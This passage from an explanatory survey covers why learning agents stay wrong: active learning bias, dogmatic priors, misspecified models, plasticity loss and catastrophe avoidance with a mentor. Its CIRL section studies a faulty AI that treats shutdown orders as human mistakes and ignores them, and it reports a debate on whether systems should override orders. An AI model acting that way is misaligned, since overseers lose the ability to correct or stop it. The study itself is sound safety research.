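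*Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (Prabhu, Dognin and Singh, 2019) provides the best evidence that uncertainty sampling can avoid the problem. Its 2,304 experiments, on eight datasets of 120,000 to 3.6 million texts, found no sign that entropy sampling favoured some classes in the final sample. With naive Bayes, an older statistical method, the batches were lopsided, but they evened out by the end.

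The starting labels mattered little too, at least for the neural classifier. When Prabhu and colleagues started it from different random sets, the samples it then chose overlapped by 43% to 80%, depending on the dataset. This was almost as much as between repeated runs from the same set, and chance would have produced less than 4%. Naive Bayes depended much more on its starting set in some datasets, with overlaps of only about 15%.

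These results don't contradict Guo and colleagues', even though both groups used the same encyclopedia data. On that data, Prabhu and colleagues' learner requested about 1,400 labels in each of 39 batches, so a single batch was more than ten times Guo and colleagues' entire labelling budget. Prabhu and colleagues also used datasets with classes of equal size and assumed that no new kinds of text would appear later. A learner can still miss clusters within a class when the classes are balanced, so an archive could have many labelled texts about sport but none about sailing.

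### Committees and surviving rules

Training several classifiers and asking about the cases on which they disagree helps only if at least some of them differ where the others are wrong. Suppose a committee of pump classifiers learns from different subsets of the same ten labels, all from quiet and loud pumps. Every member trained on both kinds puts its cut-off between 4.5 and 5.5, and they all label the faint pumps as sound. They disagree only about middling pumps, so a committee of a thousand would ask much the same questions as one classifier. In Prabhu and colleagues' experiments, five networks together also chose samples similar to those a single network chose.

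Disagreement-based methods consider every rule consistent with the labels so far, not just the few that training happened to produce. In the simplest version, due to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, cases arrive one at a time. If all the remaining rules give a case the same label, the learner accepts that label without requesting the true one. If any two differ, it requests the label and discards the rules that got it wrong. When only quiet and loud pumps have been labelled, every cut-off between about 1 and 9 remains. Cut-offs below 1.2 classify the faint pumps as worn, and the others classify at least some of them as sound, so the learner requests a label for the next faint pump that arrives.

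This version discards a rule after a single mistake, and no cut-off fits all the pumps, so it would soon discard every one. Dasgupta describes a later algorithm that keeps every rule whose error so far is within some margin of the best, and narrows the margin as it gets more data. At first the learner keeps both the 5 and 1.1 cut-offs, and asks about faint and middling pumps as they arrive. Once the margin is below the 2.5-point difference between the two cut-offs' errors, it can discard the cut-off of 5.

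The learner also adds the labels it inferred to its data, so the mix of cases stays representative. Some inferred labels may be wrong, but all surviving rules agree on them, so a wrong label adds the same amount to each of these rules' errors and does not change which rule looks best.

Let ν be the error of the best available rule and ε the extra error we will accept. When ε is much smaller than ν, random labelling needs on the order of dν/ε² labels, where d measures how flexible the rules are. The disagreement-based algorithm needs about θdν²/ε². The disagreement coefficient θ measures how quickly the region where the surviving rules disagree shrinks as those rules get closer to the best one. If ν is 0.025 and ε is 0.001, then ν/ε² is 25,000 and ν²/ε² is 625, so the algorithm needs about a fortieth as many labels, apart from θ and other constants. Dasgupta notes that in some problems no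 active learner can avoid the ν²/ε² term.

Keeping track of every surviving rule is usually impractical, but the simple version has a shortcut. The learner uses an ordinary training program to fit all the data twice, with the new case labelled one way and then the other. If both attempts succeed, some surviving rules disagree about the case. But a neural network big enough to fit any set of labels would succeed both times for every new case, so the learner would request every label.

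These methods also do not correct errors that all the good rules share. The pump learner eventually settles near 1.1, the best single cut-off, and then confidently calls middling pumps worn even when they are sound. It has stopped asking about the pumps that this cut-off gets wrong.

### Giving every case a chance

Choosing questions selectively distorts the data even when the learner misses no group. Hughes, Bull and colleagues (*On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support*, 2022) studied systems that monitor structures such as bridges and request an inspection when knowing the structure's condition is worth more than the inspection costs. Maintenance decisions improved at first but got worse later in learning. The system modelled what sensor readings look like in each condition, but the inspected cases were not typical of any condition. Classifiers that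 learn only how to tell the conditions apart were much less affected.

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) corrects this distortion with weights. For each case, the learner sets a probability p and requests the label with that probability. If it gets the label, it gives the case a weight of 1/p. Each case therefore counts once on average, however the learner chose its probabilities.

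Suppose the learner has a pool of 10,000 pumps and asks about every middling pump, but asks about each faint one with a probability of only 10%. It gets labels for about 50 of the 500 faint pumps and counts each label ten times, so they count as about 500. The weighted error is now about 500 pumps for the cut-off of 5 and 250 for the cut-off of 1.1, so the learner correctly picks 1.1.

Their guarantee applies to any distribution of cases and any finite set H of candidate rules, provided that p never falls below some minimum p_min greater than zero. After T cases, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted error of every rule is within

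(√2 / p_min) · √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / T)

of its true error. This gap shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the learner is consistent. If some group has p = 0, the guarantee no longer holds, because no weight can make up for cases that the learner never asks about.

Rare questions make the estimates noisier. If the learner asks about a misjudged case with probability p = 0.1, the case adds 10 to a rule's total error one time in ten and nothing otherwise. This is right on average but has a variance of 9, which rises to 99 when p = 0.01. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that the learner needs at most 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary learning, which is a factor of 200 for p_min = 0.1 and 20,000 for p_min = 0.01. These are worst cases, but they show that a tiny minimum probability gives little practical protection.

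A better choice is to set p according to how much the surviving rules' predictions differ. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this never needs many more labels than ordinary learning. With this choice, p can safely fall to zero where the surviving rules all agree, because the best rule is very probably one of them. On images of handwritten 3s and 5s, their learner did about as well as one that saw every label, while asking for fewer than a third of the labels.

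Another test used a committee of ten decision trees and gave the learner at least a 10% chance of asking about each case, even when all ten trees agreed on a wrong answer. This version matched ordinary learning with 65.6% of the labels. The saving is smaller, but it doesn't depend on any of the trees being right.

### Checking each cluster

A learner can also look for groups in the unlabelled data before it has any classifier. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) describes a learner that starts by arranging all the cases in a tree of clusters, where large clusters split into smaller ones. The learner asks for the labels of random cases from each cluster it is considering. When a cluster contains a mixture of labels, the learner splits it and samples the parts. When the labels in a cluster nearly all agree, it asks mostly about other clusters. At the end, every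 case gets the majority label of its cluster.

The pump learner would find that the pool is mixed, split it, and keep splitting until it separated the faint pumps from the quiet ones. It could make almost no errors if the tree also divided the middling pumps near a reading of 5, because it labels clusters directly and does not need a single cut-off. Dasgupta and Hsu prove that if the tree can be divided into m nearly pure clusters, a number of labels roughly proportional to m is enough to label almost all the data correctly.

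Dasgupta and Hsu's learner samples each cluster in proportion to its size times an upper estimate of its error. By the simpler of their formulas, this estimate is still about 1% after 100 labels that all agree, so questions about such a cluster become rare but do not stop. The method needs the cluster tree to reflect the labels to some extent, and a small group inside a large, apparently pure cluster may still go undetected for a long time.

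The method can also do worse than labelling cases chosen at random. In an example from Dasgupta and Hsu, two clusters each hold half the data. The minority label makes up 5% of cluster A and 50% of cluster B, and the learner asks ten times as many questions in B as in A. If splitting B further cannot separate its labels, but splitting A would remove all of A's errors, most of the learner's questions are wasted. Dasgupta and Hsu show that the loss is limited, because this can happen only when even the best available division leaves many errors.

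*Active learning using region-based sampling* (Dasgupta and Freund, 2023) uses overlapping regions of different sizes. If a case lies in one region where most labels are positive and another where most are negative, the learner treats it as a known unknown and asks more questions nearby. But a small neighbourhood with different labels can always lie inside a region that appears to have mostly one label, so the learner pairs each of these targeted questions with one about a case drawn at random from the whole pool. This at most doubles the number of questions, and half of them do not depend on the learner's current predictions.

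A person can sometimes point the learner to a missed group. An archivist who knows that sailing is a sport can search for "regatta" and label the results. Levonian and Lee, in *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification*, simulated users who did this and found that searching could give a classifier its first positive examples without harming its performance on new texts, particularly when positives were rare. However, cases found by searching are not a random sample, so they do not give an unbiased estimate of how well the classifier performs.

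### When the boundary itself is a poor place to ask

Uncertainty sampling can also fail when the learner has not missed any group. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2023), in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, compared it with random labelling on 15 datasets, each with more than 100 features. When there were far fewer labels than features, uncertainty sampling did worse than random labelling more than half the time, and this held across a wide range of labelling budgets for most of the datasets. With larger budgets, it usually did better.

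To rule out a bad start as the cause, researchers let the learner choose cases by how close they were to the true boundary, and its results got worse. If only one of 1,000 features determines the label, cases near the true boundary hardly differ in that feature but differ as much as any others in the remaining 999. A classifier with few labels can separate these cases by accidental differences in the irrelevant features, which tilts its boundary. Cases further from the true boundary differ more in the relevant feature.

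The remedies for missed groups help only to a limited extent here. Țifrea and colleagues tried mixing in random questions, but random labelling alone was still better for a large share of budgets. Starting with more random labels narrowed the gap. So did removing the quarter or half of cases nearest the best boundary, but a learner cannot do this in practice because that boundary is unknown. Excluding cases near the learner's own estimated boundary instead did not help.

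## Beliefs and networks that later answers do not change

Greedy learners and active learners stay wrong mostly because they never collect the evidence that would correct them. A learner can also stay wrong after receiving that evidence, either because it interprets the evidence to fit what it already believes or because earlier training has made it worse at learning.

### Beliefs that evidence cannot move

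Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the prior probability is zero, the odds stay at zero whatever the evidence. If the prior is 10⁻⁶, the likelihood ratio has to be about a million to bring the hypothesis to even odds.

Sometimes that much evidence arrives quickly. Suppose the delivery robot starts with a probability of 10⁻⁶ that shiny floors are dangerous, and each warning from the operator is ten times more likely if they are dangerous than if they are safe. After five independent warnings, the robot is still 91% confident that the floors are safe, just above the threshold below which it asks. A sixth warning brings it to even odds.

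The warnings may not be independent, though. If the robot thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that this operator warns about every shiny floor, safe or not, then even an endless series of warnings can raise the odds of danger at most a thousandfold, to about one in a thousand. To become more confident of the danger, the robot would need evidence from another source.

A learner that rules nothing out can also get stuck. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this for AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. AIXI gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, updates by Bayes' rule and plans perfectly. Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic prior" that makes the agent follow almost any policy π they choose, however poor. This prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves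 normally while the agent follows π, but sends it to "hell", where the reward is zero for ever, once it departs from π.

While the agent follows π, the hell hypothesis predicts exactly the same observations as the ordinary mixture of environments, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the agent's belief in hell never changes. The agent gives hell a probability of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number that Leike and Hutter can choose, and gives the ordinary mixture the remaining ε/(1 + ε). If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects at most ε/(1 + ε) from departing from π, which is less than ε. It therefore keeps to π as long as it expects more than ε from it. With ε = 0.1, the agent is about 91% sure of hell and expects at most about 0.09 from any departure, so it will stay with a policy that yields an average reward of 0.2 even if another would yield 0.9.

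This prior is contrived, and Leike and Hutter describe such choices as unlucky or adversarial. But it shows that an agent can give every possibility some probability and still not learn to act well. Added exploration can help, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as one suitable method. The agent then tests its belief by departing from π, which is a mistake if hell is real.

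### When every hypothesis is false

AIXI's hypotheses include the true one if a program can generate its environment. Practical learners consider far fewer hypotheses, and often none of them is true, a problem called misspecification. A Bayesian learner then usually settles on whichever hypothesis predicts the data best, and may become certain of it even though it is false.

Suppose an option succeeds 50% of the time, but a learner considers only two possible rates, 30% and 60%, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 60%, and each failure multiplies them by 4/7. After 100 trials with 50 successes, the odds are (8/7)^50, or about 800 to 1. After 200 trials with 100 successes, they are about 630,000 to 1. The learner keeps seeing a rate of 50% but becomes more and more certain that the rate is 60%. If each success is worth 1, the learner will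 keep choosing this option over one that reliably gives 0.55.

The error can get worse if the learner also acts on it. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) analyses a person who is completely certain of an inflated estimate of his own ability and uses his results to learn about something else, such as how good his team is.

For example, suppose a manager's output is his ability plus his team's quality, minus half a point for each point by which the amount he delegates differs from that quality. His ability is 10, but he is certain that it is 12. The team's quality is 20, so the best amount to delegate is 20. At first he judges the team correctly, delegates 20 and expects an output of 32, but gets 30. Since he never doubts his own ability, he concludes that the team is weaker than he thought and delegates less. This lowers output further, and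 he blames the team again.

He stops revising his estimate of the team's quality at 16, where his results match his expectations. He delegates 16 and expects an output of 12 + 16 = 28, and he gets 10 + 20 − 0.5 × 4 = 28. If he had been unable to change how much he delegated, his estimate would have stopped at about 18.7 and his output would have stayed at 30. His estimate and output fall further when delegating the wrong amount does more harm. If each point of difference between the amount he delegates and the team's true quality reduces output by 0.9 instead of 0.5, his estimate falls to 0 and his output to 12.

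Heidhues and colleagues prove that both patterns hold in a broad class of situations, and that under fairly general conditions the person's belief converges to such a stable point with probability 1. By then he predicts his average output correctly, so he will not discover the mistake by comparing his forecast errors with the random variation he expects.

Underconfidence does much less harm than overconfidence. A manager who thinks his ability is 8 will be pleasantly surprised, overrate the team and delegate too much. Output then drops, which lowers his estimate of the team until it settles at about 21.3, and he loses less than one point. Overconfidence is harmless if the best action depends only on the combined strength of manager and team, because the manager's two errors cancel.

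### When a learner abandons a wrong model

The manager never considers that his ability might be 10. Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studied learners who do consider an alternative. They act on one model at a time and switch to a rival when the Bayes factor exceeds a threshold. The Bayes factor is the probability the rival model gave to the data so far, divided by the probability the current model gave.

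Suppose the manager switches models only when the Bayes factor passes 20, and the rival model is true, with an ability of 10 and a team quality of 20. Once he delegates 16, both models predict an output of 28, so his results no longer give evidence for the true model over his own. If he delegates 16 from the start, and the prior probability of a team quality of 16 under his model was 10%, the Bayes factor can never exceed 10, so he never switches.

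Ba proves a general version of this. A wrong model can persist against any rival, including the true model, if it meets two conditions. It must have a stable state in which it correctly predicts the results of the actions it recommends, and its prior must give the parameter values that support this state a total probability greater than 1 divided by the switching threshold. If the model has no such state, the learner eventually abandons it when the true model is available, however high the threshold.

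In Ba's model, overconfidence can persist in this way, but underconfidence often cannot. Suppose the underconfident manager can delegate only 20 or 24. When he delegates 20, he infers from his results that the team's quality is 24, so he delegates more. When he delegates 24, he infers a quality of about 21.3, so he goes back to 20. No single estimate of the team fits both sets of results, and the true model eventually fits much better.

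A lower threshold makes it easier to leave a wrong model, but also to leave the right one after a run of misleading results. A simple wrong model can be more persistent than the correct one, because its prior is spread over fewer possibilities. These results depend on the switching rule. In Ba (2025), *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"*, learners compare only the best-fitting version of each model. Under that rule, when outcomes vary continuously, any model can be abandoned for some rival, because a flexible enough rival can fit the noise better than the true model does.

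### Certain of the wrong goal

A robot that learns a person's goals from demonstrations has to assume something about what else the person could have done. In *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020), a user steers a robot arm with a joystick to teach it to carry coffee upright. The user is inexperienced, and spilling 75% of the coffee is the best they can manage. If the robot assumes that the user could have made any movement, it concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee.

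More demonstrations make this worse. Suppose the robot considers two goals, keeping the coffee and spilling it, and scores each movement by the share of coffee kept or spilled. It assumes that people choose each movement with probability proportional to e^score. If it thinks the user could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, each demonstration multiplies the odds of the spilling goal by e^0.5, or about 1.65. After ten demonstrations, the odds are about 150 to 1 in favour of spilling. If the robot knew that the user could spill only 75% or 100%, the same ten demonstrations would make the odds 12 to 1 in favour of keeping the coffee.

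Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, with a perfectly rational user, a robot that overestimates the user's options can at worst become fully confident of the wrong goal, while one that underestimates them can at worst learn nothing. They therefore recommend underestimating, and their simulations and user study support this. The robot can't rely on the user to show everything they can do, because people trying to teach rarely demonstrate bad options on purpose. In an example with two possible movements, the chance of seeing the worse one within 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

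An agent that has the wrong goal may also misread an order to stop. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework for AI systems that assist a person, the system tries to maximise the person's reward without knowing exactly what it is. According to earlier theorems, such a system has a reason to obey a shutdown order, because the order is evidence that stopping is better. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how one programming error can remove that reason.

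In Carey's game, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows θ. A safe action is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. With a probability of 10%, the system has a sign error and values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. A system with this error ranks the risky action highest whatever θ is. If the human orders it to shut down, it learns nothing useful from the order, because shutting down is never best under its own reward function. It can only treat the order as one of the occasional mistakes it expects people to make.

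In 5% of games, the system is faulty and θ is 1. These games contribute 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the average, and no game can earn more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. If the system is instead hard-coded to obey shutdown orders, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the system down if it does something else. This earns 1 in the 90% of games where the system works and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. Hard-coding also fails if the faulty system can avoid the state in which the shutdown order works.

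Researchers disagree about whether a system should ever ignore a person's orders. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that Milli and colleagues saw ignoring orders as sometimes desirable, since a system that understands a person's goals can sometimes do better than it would by following that person's mistaken orders. Their theorem assumes that the system's beliefs about the goal are correct given the evidence. Carey replies that a shutdown button is meant for cases where such assumptions fail. Milli and colleagues also proposed that the system follow orders for an initial period and test whether its model predicts them. Carey thinks a system that can detect only some kinds of misspecification will still ignore correction when it has a kind it cannot detect.

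### Adding hypotheses the learner lacked

One reply to these arguments is that a learner need not be limited to the hypotheses it started with. In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018) built an agent that adds new ones with help from an expert. In their example, an agent growing barley chooses the grain and fertiliser each season. One harvest is badly deformed, and a neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in high temperatures and that fungicide prevents it. The agent had no concept of fungus and did not know it could apply fungicide. It would probably not have discovered either by planting more barley.

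After such advice, the agent adds the new factors and actions to its model and learns how they relate to the rest of it. It can also revise its earlier beliefs about causes and rewards. It changes its set of hypotheses as little as the evidence allows. It can't go back to check whether there was fungus in earlier seasons. In simulations on randomly generated problems, the agent learned the best policy even when its initial model lacked factors critical to that policy.

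The expert can also volunteer advice when the agent gets something wrong. The delivery robot is too confident to ask about wet floors, but an operator who saw it approach a puddle could introduce the idea of wetness.

Innes and colleagues assume an expert who knows the whole problem and always gives sincere, competent and relevant advice. They also assume the agent's starting list of factors is incomplete but contains nothing false. Their method adds missing factors, whereas Carey's faulty system already has the relevant factor and gives it the wrong sign. That system would also have to accept the expert's correction as evidence. Starting with every possible hypothesis is impractical because, as Carey points out, reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

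### Networks that learn less from new data

Most neural networks have no explicit prior, but the weights a network has already learned can act like one when it trains on new data. Much of the evidence comes from experiments published between 2019 and 2024, with networks that were small by current standards.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier on a random half of a dataset and then on the whole. They compared this "warm start" with training on the whole dataset from fresh random weights. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, the fresh network classified 78.0% of new images correctly and the warm-started one 74.4%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds, the figures were 41.4% and 35.0%. On photographs of house numbers, an easier task, the two networks were almost equal.

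Nothing was wrong with the early data, and both networks fitted their training data equally well. A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to cause damage. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, was hardly affected. When Ash and Adams supplied the images in batches of 1,000, the gap between the networks grew as more data arrived. Active learners also receive their labels in batches, and Ash and Adams note that people using neural networks for active learning commonly retrain from scratch after each round of questions.

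Before each new round, their remedy, called shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise. Shrinking the weights usually leaves the network's answers unchanged but makes it less confident in them. In their main tests, this closed most or all of the gap, and the network still trained faster than one with fresh weights.

Early wrong generalisations can do more harm to an agent that learns by trial, because a bad policy also affects the data it collects. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested this on a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. They let the agent collect only 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on them, and then trained it normally with one update per step. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

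That experiment was deliberately extreme, so they also trained an agent with nine updates per step, which performed poorly too. They then gave all the data it had collected to a new agent with the same design but fresh networks. The new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected enough evidence to learn the task but could not use it.

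Long training can have a similar effect even without a bad start. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of small tasks, such as telling images of cats from images of houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear classifier, or worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

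In another experiment, a network started with five kinds of image and received five more at a time, until it had 100. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch at each stage, so its earlier learning helped. After 40 kinds it began to do worse than the retrained network, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. The effect was much more severe in a simulated ant learning to walk. It improved for about 3 million training steps, then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, although its surroundings had not changed.

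Over time, many of the networks' units became inactive or redundant, and in the ant experiment the weights kept growing. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that researchers have moved away from early overfitting as an explanation and towards measurable causes like these. This weakens the case that a network's first experiences have an unusually lasting effect on it. A network that has lost plasticity will be slow to learn anything new, including corrections to early errors.

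It is unclear how far these findings apply to large language models. The size of the effect in small image classifiers and simulated robots is a poor guide to its size in a large model. Dohare and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a systematic study of large language models was impossible because a single training run cost millions of dollars. They also noted that developers usually freeze a language model's weights before release, in which case it can't learn from users' corrections by changing its weights. Theoretical work continues, for example in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026).

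### Forgetting a danger after learning to avoid it

An agent can also lose a correct belief by acting on it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* with a simple game in which a player walks on a hill. The player earns more reward higher up, but falls off and ends the game if it goes too far. The best policy is to climb almost to the edge and then turn back.

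The agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action. It quickly learned a good policy and stopped falling, but with more training it switched to always walking uphill and fell again. Once the agent avoids the edge, its new data contain no falls. If it stores only its most recent experiences, the old falls eventually drop out of its memory, and if it stores everything, they become a tiny share of its data. The reward for height then dominates the network's updates, and nothing keeps the agent away from the edge. In a second task, where the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, accidents settled at a constant rate and never stopped.

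Lipton and colleagues added a second network that estimates how likely an accident is within the next few steps. This network has its own store of states that came shortly before accidents, and half of its training examples always come from that store. The agent subtracts a penalty in proportion to the estimate when it updates its main network. With this addition, every agent in the hill game stopped falling within 14 attempts.

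This method needs someone to define what counts as an accident, and the agent still has to experience some. The results on three Atari games were more mixed. In one, the agent scored higher but lost lives about as often as before. The researchers also tried a simpler remedy in the hill and pole tasks. They replayed accidents more often when training the ordinary network, but this did no better than the original method.

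### Resets and replay

Nikishin and colleagues treated primacy bias by periodically replacing some or all of the network's weights with new random ones, while keeping the agent's stored experiences. They tested these resets on three learning methods, averaging the middle half of the scores. On 26 Atari games, resets raised this average from 0.38 to 0.48. On simulated robots, they raised it from 501 to 656 with one method and from 569 to 762 with another. Resets brought no major benefit on some tasks.

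Performance dropped after each reset, but in the tasks examined closely it recovered quickly, sometimes within a few thousand steps. The agent could recover because it kept its stored data, and deleting that data too made performance much worse. A reset agent can also collect better data afterwards, since a better policy takes it to more informative situations.

Dohare and colleagues reset much less at a time. At each step, their method gives new random weights to a tiny share of the network's units, chosen from those it uses least. This removed the loss of accuracy in the 100-class experiment and kept the network able to learn over thousands of image tasks. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases. In the ant experiment, the new method also needed a slight penalty on large weights, because its performance was otherwise very sensitive to its settings.

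Replaying stored experiences protects against forgetting, but it also gives early data more influence. Suppose an agent stores every step and, after each new one, trains on one stored step chosen at random. Over a million steps, it will train on its 1,000th step ln(1,000,000/1,000) ≈ 7 times on average, but on its 500,000th only ln 2 ≈ 0.7 times. Keeping only recent data reduces this imbalance but risks the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues observed.

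Resetting a network's weights also does not add evidence that is missing from its stored data. If a CoinRun agent starts again with a new network but the same levels, it will still find the coin only at the far right, and may well learn again to run right, even past a coin placed elsewhere. The delivery robot could reset its network every night, but if its stored crossings of shiny floors all ended safely, it would learn each time that shiny floors are safe.

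## Mistakes that cannot be undone

A greedy learner that settles on the worse option loses a little in every round, and a network that has stopped learning can start again with fresh weights. The delivery robot, however, cannot recover from its fall on a wet floor. A catastrophe here means any harm that no later good behaviour can make up for, even if it is only the loss of one robot.

Most mathematical guarantees for learning agents do not cover catastrophes. Under these guarantees, the agent's average regret shrinks towards zero because the agent tries everything until it knows what works. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two common ways to make such guarantees possible. One is to assume that the environment has no traps, which are states that permanently reduce the reward an agent can get once it enters them. The other is to divide time into episodes and return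 the agent to its starting point after each one.

Some researchers drop the assumption that the agent can return to the start, but measure regret only from its current state. An agent in a trap then does as well as anyone could from inside it, so entering the trap adds little regret. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to meet this standard in enough different environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. This is unacceptable for a spacecraft or a surgical robot, unless a simulation captures everything that matters about the real task.

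### Why trial and error alone cannot be safe

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one leading to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to a state that gives 0 forever. The agent has no information about which is which.

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, one leading permanently to heaven, where it gets full reward, and the other to hell, where it gets none. It doesn't know which is which, and takes the first action with probability p. It ends up in hell with probability 1 − p if the first action leads to heaven, and with probability p if the second does. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so in one of the two possible worlds the agent loses, on average, at least about half of the available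 reward, however long it runs. A better learning algorithm doesn't help, because the agent gets its first evidence only after it has made an irreversible choice. Avoiding untried actions doesn't help either, because the untried action may be the one that leads to heaven. The agent needs information from another source, such as prior knowledge or a person it can ask.

Average regret is also the wrong measure when a single mistake can cause an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose an agent makes √T mistakes in T steps, and each mistake has a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe.

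| Steps | Mistakes | Average risk per step | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% | practically zero |

This agent learns well by the usual standard, because its average risk falls towards zero. But it has a 0.9 chance of surviving each mistake, so its chance of surviving them all is 0.9 raised to the number of mistakes, which also falls towards zero. To survive, the agent has to keep its total risk small, not just its average risk. The total can even shrink as the planned run gets longer, because designers can give an agent with a longer run stricter settings from the start.

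### An agent with a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that can ask a mentor for help. At each step t, the agent observes a situation x and either chooses an action y or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ_t(x, y) is the chance that the action avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs over all T steps is therefore the chance of surviving them all. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

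The agent never observes these payoffs, because in real life one can see whether a crash happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. The mentor follows a fixed policy, π^m, which doesn't have to be perfect, but we can only expect the agent to survive about as well as the mentor would. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if a high-stakes use has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI there.

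The agent also needs a way to apply an answer to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means that for any two situations x and x′,

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

An agent in situation x could do what the mentor would do in x, or what the mentor would do in another situation, x′. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe differs between these two choices by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′. For example, if x is the slope of a ramp in degrees and L is 0.02, an agent on a 6-degree ramp that copies what the mentor did on a 5-degree ramp adds at most two percentage points to its risk.

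### Why occasional questions are not enough

Ideally the agent would also become self-sufficient, so that the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help falls to zero as its run gets longer. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent cannot, in general, do this and still reliably avoid catastrophe. For any agent that becomes self-sufficient, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as the run length T grows, which means that there are worlds in which the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

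Suppose, for simplicity, that there are 1,000 kinds of situation, exactly one is dangerous, and an agent can't infer anything about the others from an answer about any one kind. An agent that asks about 50 kinds has a 95% chance (950/1,000) of missing the dangerous one.

In the actual proof, situations are random points between 0 and 1, and Plaut and colleagues divide this range into f equal regions. In each region, one of two actions carries no risk, and a separate coin flip decides which. The other action is harmless at the edges of the region and riskiest in the middle, where it has an L/(2f) chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk cannot be higher, because local generalisation limits how steeply it can change and it has to return to zero by the end of the region.

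With 1,000 regions and L = 1, the wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 4,000. An agent that has asked about 50 regions must guess in the other 950. It guesses wrong about half the time, so its risk per step is about 1 in 8,400. The chance that it has caused a catastrophe is about 70% after 10,000 steps and over 99.99% after 100,000.

More regions are harder to cover with questions, but each mistake then lowers the chance of survival by less. If there were as many regions as steps, even an agent that was wrong every time would survive with probability at least about e^(−L/2), which is 61% for L = 1. The proof therefore uses more regions than the agent can ask about, but far fewer than there are steps. This is possible whenever the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls to zero. The result holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of situations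 in advance.

### When asking less and less is safe

The proof relies on a mentor whose policy could contain any combination of a thousand coin flips. Most useful policies have more structure. Plaut and colleagues also prove a positive theorem, which assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn.

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases to which a class of rules can give every possible combination of answers. The single cut-offs in the pump example have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any one pump as sound or worn, but they can never label one pump worn and another sound if the second has a higher reading. A finite VC dimension is enough if no tiny set of situations comes up too often. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter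 condition that even single cut-offs on a continuous scale fail.

If one of these conditions and local generalisation hold, there is an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both fall to zero. It works with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each policy a weight. At each step it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor, and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
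2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks up the action that policy recommends.
3. It finds the most similar situation in its memory in which the mentor took that same action. If even this one is further away than a set distance, it asks the mentor.
4. If the situation is close enough, it takes the recommended action.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check ensures that each mistake adds at most L times the set distance to the risk. As T grows, the set distance shrinks fast enough for the total added risk to go to zero.

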